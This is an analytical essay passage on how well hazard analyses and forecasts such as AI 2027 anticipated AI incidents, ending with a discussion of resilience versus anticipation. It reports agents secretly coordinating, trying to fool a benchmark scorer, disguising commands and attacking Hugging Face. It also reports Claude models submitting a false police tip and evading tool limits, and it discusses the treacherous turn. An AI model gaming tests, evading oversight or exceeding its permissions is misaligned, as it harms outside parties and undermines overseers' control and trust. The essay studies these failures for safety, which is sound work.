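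Suppose one theory of AI implies that 95% of serious incidents will fit "unsafe goals", and a rival theory implies 90%. By Bayes' rule, an incident that fits multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose the first theory gives a 10% chance that AI agents will jointly attack an outside company before the end of 2026, and the rival gives 1%. If the attack happens, the odds rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by about 9%. The second prediction tests the theories far better because they disagree much more about how likely the attack is.

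Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score, which is the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The score becomes informative only over many forecasts, and nobody will ever have a long series of AI catastrophes to average.

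Most hazard analyses describe what could happen but not when, so it is fairer to ask whether one included a scenario close enough to the event to suggest the right safeguard than to judge it as a forecast. Long lists pass this test too easily. A database of 1,725 risks will contain something that resembles almost any incident, but a developer who read it beforehand would not have known which entry to act on.

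Warnings that work create the opposite problem. If a hospital reads a warning about the rush for antibiotics and limits its AI's orders, the rush may never happen, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible.

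OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

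Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed, from reading about the benchmark, that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained a command disguised as a different one, though the disguises it found were small, obvious tests.

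*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

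The closest precedent had come from OpenAI itself in September 2024, when its safety report on a model called o1 described a hacking test in which the target program had failed to start. The model got the answer anyway by going through the system that ran the test. OpenAI connected this with instrumental convergence, the reason Carlsmith gave for expecting AI systems to seek power. As in 2026, the trigger was a task that nobody could complete as intended, but o1 acted alone and affected only the test.

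Researchers had already described the general danger. Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree has a branch for failed containment, but the system that escapes is a superintelligence that has already improved itself. The agents in July were much weaker and were only trying to pass a test.

*AI 2027* was closer on timing. In its scenario, a developer's safety team finds in January 2027 that its newest model could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. Real agents did some of the hacking half a year earlier, but they did it to get a better score, whereas the scenario's safety team was worried about survival and replication.

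Several of the methods for finding hazards left out events like the break-in. The prompts that Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues wrote for loss of control excluded systems with several AI agents. The Google DeepMind grid that Koessler and Schuett reproduced had question marks in two cells, both for interacting AIs with wrongly learned goals. It is unknown whether the break-in belongs in either cell, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

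In SaferAI's nine cybercrime scenarios, people or states used AI as a tool to carry out attacks, but nobody had asked for the attack on Hugging Face in July. Jackson and colleagues point out that established cybersecurity risk frameworks have the same limitation, because their designers had human attackers in mind and did not allow for an AI that attacks on its own initiative.

In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a member of the team that runs the online forum LessWrong summarised the result fairly. The commenter said that people had long predicted ruthless, deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals, but that he or she had not predicted details such as agents recruiting others that had little budget left. Those details matter for safety because engineers can do little with a general warning that an AI may cheat. If they know that an agent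 with an impossible task may look for other agents, they can remove the impossible tasks and check that the agents really can't reach one another.

Outsiders should also wait before judging a prediction, because early accounts of an incident can change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* followed OpenAI's first account and gave the motive as stealing the benchmark's solutions. A prediction of this motive would have looked exactly right in July but only partly right by the end of August.

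### Unintended actions on real websites

The second event involved less skill and did less damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a data restriction, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

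On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. When it reached a page about the murder, it wrote in the police form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

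Safety engineers know this sort of failure well. The prompts by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues cover missing safety rules. A team could have found the gap in an afternoon by asking what else an agent can do on a web page besides the five things on the list. In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues had also told assessors to consider a system's permissions and surroundings, and harm from incompetence as well as competence. These analyses come closer to the October events than anything in the older writing on superintelligence.

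None of the studies mentioned a police tip line, nor could they reasonably have been expected to. A more serious mistake was to assume that danger grows with ability. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main models, and filling in a form takes almost no skill, so a capability threshold would not have flagged the risk. The McLean study of MILTON also left out the dangers of connecting its AGI to the internet, though in the Haiku case most of the danger came from the internet connection.

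Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Like the computer on the Mars Polar Lander, Claude was acting on a false picture of where it was, and STPA describes this kind of accident well. But an analyst who drew only the usual diagram, with people as controllers and the AI below them, might have looked for mistaken beliefs only in the people.

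The break-in, the false tip and the four earlier incidents all began in tests. Most of the methods above treat testing as a source of evidence or a safeguard, and rarely as something that could hurt people outside the company. A developer could correct this by running a hazard analysis on each new test and including possible harms to the public.

### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual because it made many predictions that could be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 and said their goal was to predict accurately. They described AI progress period by period, with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. To prevent a common misreading, they added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI at publication, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

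Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first nine months with reality. They expressed each result as a pace, so that 100% means progress exactly as fast as the scenario had it. The overall pace was about 65%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, such as personal-assistant agents that struggle to find users while coding agents change programmers' work. Some of the measurable results were:

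| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The first miss is larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when *AI 2027* was written, so scores rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 also overestimated, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue, guessing only about half of the actual amount, while *AI 2027* predicted OpenAI's revenue well.

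Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded a scenario they had co-written, and the result depends on choices they had to make. Averaging individual predictions rather than categories raised the pace to 75%, and taking the median raised it to 84%. Predictions about how long a coding task AI can complete are harder still to grade, because the graph published in 2025 contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in that graph and 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it. Readers who saw only the graph could fairly hold them to the 66%. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo report all these figures and publish the spreadsheet.

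By July 2026 more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. Forecasts of later dates also changed. In April the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates, partly because it now thought the length of task AI can handle was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August it added two new methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. There was then a jump in November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario, although in February they had listed it among the quantities running behind.

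They describe their analysis of why their model failed to predict this as highly preliminary. The November figure also depends on METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The graded predictions for 2025 are therefore better evidence about the scenario's accuracy than the claim that events have moved ahead of it.

Three forecast revisions in 2026 all moved in the same direction. A forecaster who takes full account of the evidence should be about as likely to move the next forecast later as earlier, because any predictable change should already be in the current one. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so these are only weak evidence that the forecasters reacted too slowly.

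Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed forecasts from a wider range of groups over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Compared with these forecasts, a scenario that ran ahead of events by about a third looks reasonably accurate.

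The predictions checked so far concern the speed of AI progress, but the scenario's worst harms come later. AI 2027 has China stealing an advanced model in February 2027 and a misaligned AI working against its developer by the autumn. Nobody can grade those predictions yet. The scenario also has two endings, one in which developers race on and one in which they slow down, so it will be hard to say which outcome would have proved it wrong. An accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue is some reason to take the scenario seriously on AI progress, but it is little evidence that the scenario is right about misalignment.

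### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Forecasts of extremely unlikely disasters present a different problem, because nobody can build up a track record with them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. They considered the arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth. An expert who calculates a tiny risk assumes that the argument behind the calculation is sound. It could be unsound because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a mistake.

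Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is flawed. Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if this one were. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as large. The sum is about one in 100,000, and refining the original calculation to one in a trillion would leave it practically unchanged.

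The best historical case is the fear that an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, raised it in 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made some air hot enough for fusion, and that fusion made the surrounding air hot enough too, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the project tested the first bomb in July 1945.

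Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. The report compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, even when the physicists made extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, so any reaction would die out. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

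In 1946, physicists at Los Alamos correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. People could not have told which calculation was sound from the physicists' confidence alone.

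The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability. If Compton did have that limit, he could have misapplied it. In the example above, the calculated risk of one in a billion is far below the limit, but allowing for a flawed argument raises the risk to ten in a million, which is over it.

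The formula works for ordinary risks too. If a vendor tells the hospital that its theatre has a one in a billion chance of running out of blood each year, the hospital should ask how often the vendor's analyses are wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, and the true risk in those cases is the 14.4% from the fault tree above, the total risk is about 1 in 7,000.

Critics can fairly object that the 1% risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is a guess. If that risk were one in a million instead, the total would be only two in a billion. Using 1% for every imaginable disaster would make even a hospital's printers seem dangerous. The estimate has to reflect how worrying the danger would look without the safety argument. Fears about the atmosphere rested on a known reaction that releases energy, but there is no known way for the printers to cause a disaster.

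Adding a second argument helps much more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both fail one time in a million. If the chance of harm is 1% when all the arguments offered are flawed, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 100 million. Outside review of a developer's risk report is worth having for the same reason, provided the reviewers don't depend on the developer's data and assumptions.

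The argument is much weaker against larger estimates. If there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind Carlsmith's original 5% estimate is flawed, and the risk in that case is 2%, the overall estimate falls to 4.1%. If the risk in that case is 20%, it rises to 9.5%. Allowing for error can hardly lower an estimate of one in a billion, so doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate mainly weakens claims of near-certain safety.

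### Resilience instead of prediction

If predictions are so often vague or wrong, societies might do better to prepare for surprises in general. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued this in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He criticised what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try something until its promoters have shown that it will do no harm. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things on a small scale, so the rule stops them from learning how to be safer. In his view, it also blocks products that would have prevented other harms, and leads people to spend money on imagined disasters instead of on coping with real ones.

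Wildavsky's alternative to anticipation was resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. In a hospital, a reserve of blood and pharmacists who can still order by hand would help whether the supply AI miscounts, negotiates too cleverly or stops, so nobody has to predict which failure will occur. He still thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict reliably and know how to prevent.

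Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied similar reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades, which leaves time to notice harms and respond. They recommend better reporting of incidents and stronger defences in the systems that attackers target, such as email and other software. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them would then affect everybody. In a guide published that September, they added that "normal" does not mean predictable.

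The two events of 2026 give this view some support. Experts had missed important details of both, and the harm was limited enough to repair. The companies also learned from them. Anthropic made two changes that no earlier hazard analysis had produced. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person.

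Yet people can learn from errors only once they notice them, and in these cases that took months. Bot Mutiny reports that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay over the false tip "unacceptable". One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A second search, of some 481 million transcripts, found no other case as severe.

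The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. The investigators also could not question the prototype responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. That may have been prudent, but it made the cause harder to find.

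Todd's results show that experts predict AI poorly, which favours resilience. But most of their errors were underestimates, so there may be less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. They would reply that tests of ability are weak evidence of how fast hospitals or banks change. This is a reasonable answer for harms that depend on wide adoption, but it doesn't cover the two events of 2026, since both began inside the developers' own companies, where adoption takes no time.

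### Errors that nobody can undo

The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that trial and error fails when the first error is permanent. A hospital that runs out of gloves can change its ordering rules, but if people permanently lose control of an AGI, they will not be able to apply what they learned.

A technology that could cause an irreversible disaster can look safe for a long time. If the chance of disaster is 1% each year, the technology will probably run for decades without one, even though the chance of disaster within 50 years is about 39%. Small trials could also be misleading. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, in which an AI with bad goals behaves well until it is strong enough to act on them, people would come to trust such an AI from their experience with weak systems.

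The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI is likely to act as a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They disagree mostly about whether it will arrive soon, and a forecast error of a few years in either direction would determine how much time there is to learn.

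Resilience suits harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size, such as false police tips, wrong orders, invoice fraud and most ransomware. People can count these harms, compensate the victims and correct the cause, so elaborate predictions would probably not be worth the effort. Anticipation suits harms that could be permanent or spread faster than anyone can respond, such as loss of control or an engineered pandemic. It also suits the decision to publish a powerful model for download, since nobody can recall the copies.

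The rush for antibiotics lies between the two. The deaths could not be undone, but the health system would survive and could change its rules. The best approach is to keep the first error small, for example by letting ten hospitals use the supply AI for a year before five hundred do. But ten hospitals might be too few to cause a shortage, so the trial would also have to simulate the other 490.

Developers can also study misalignment by provoking failures on purpose. Anthropic describes case studies in which models alter records, hide a change to code or steer a human co-worker, and says that such examples give abstract threat models "concrete anchor points". Researchers can then measure similar behaviour and build a safeguard before anyone is hurt, which gives them some of the benefits of trial and error for dangers too serious to discover by accident. The method works only to the extent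 that the provoked failure resembles the real one, and the agents of July 2026 had already shown how much a model's behaviour can depend on how it interprets the test.
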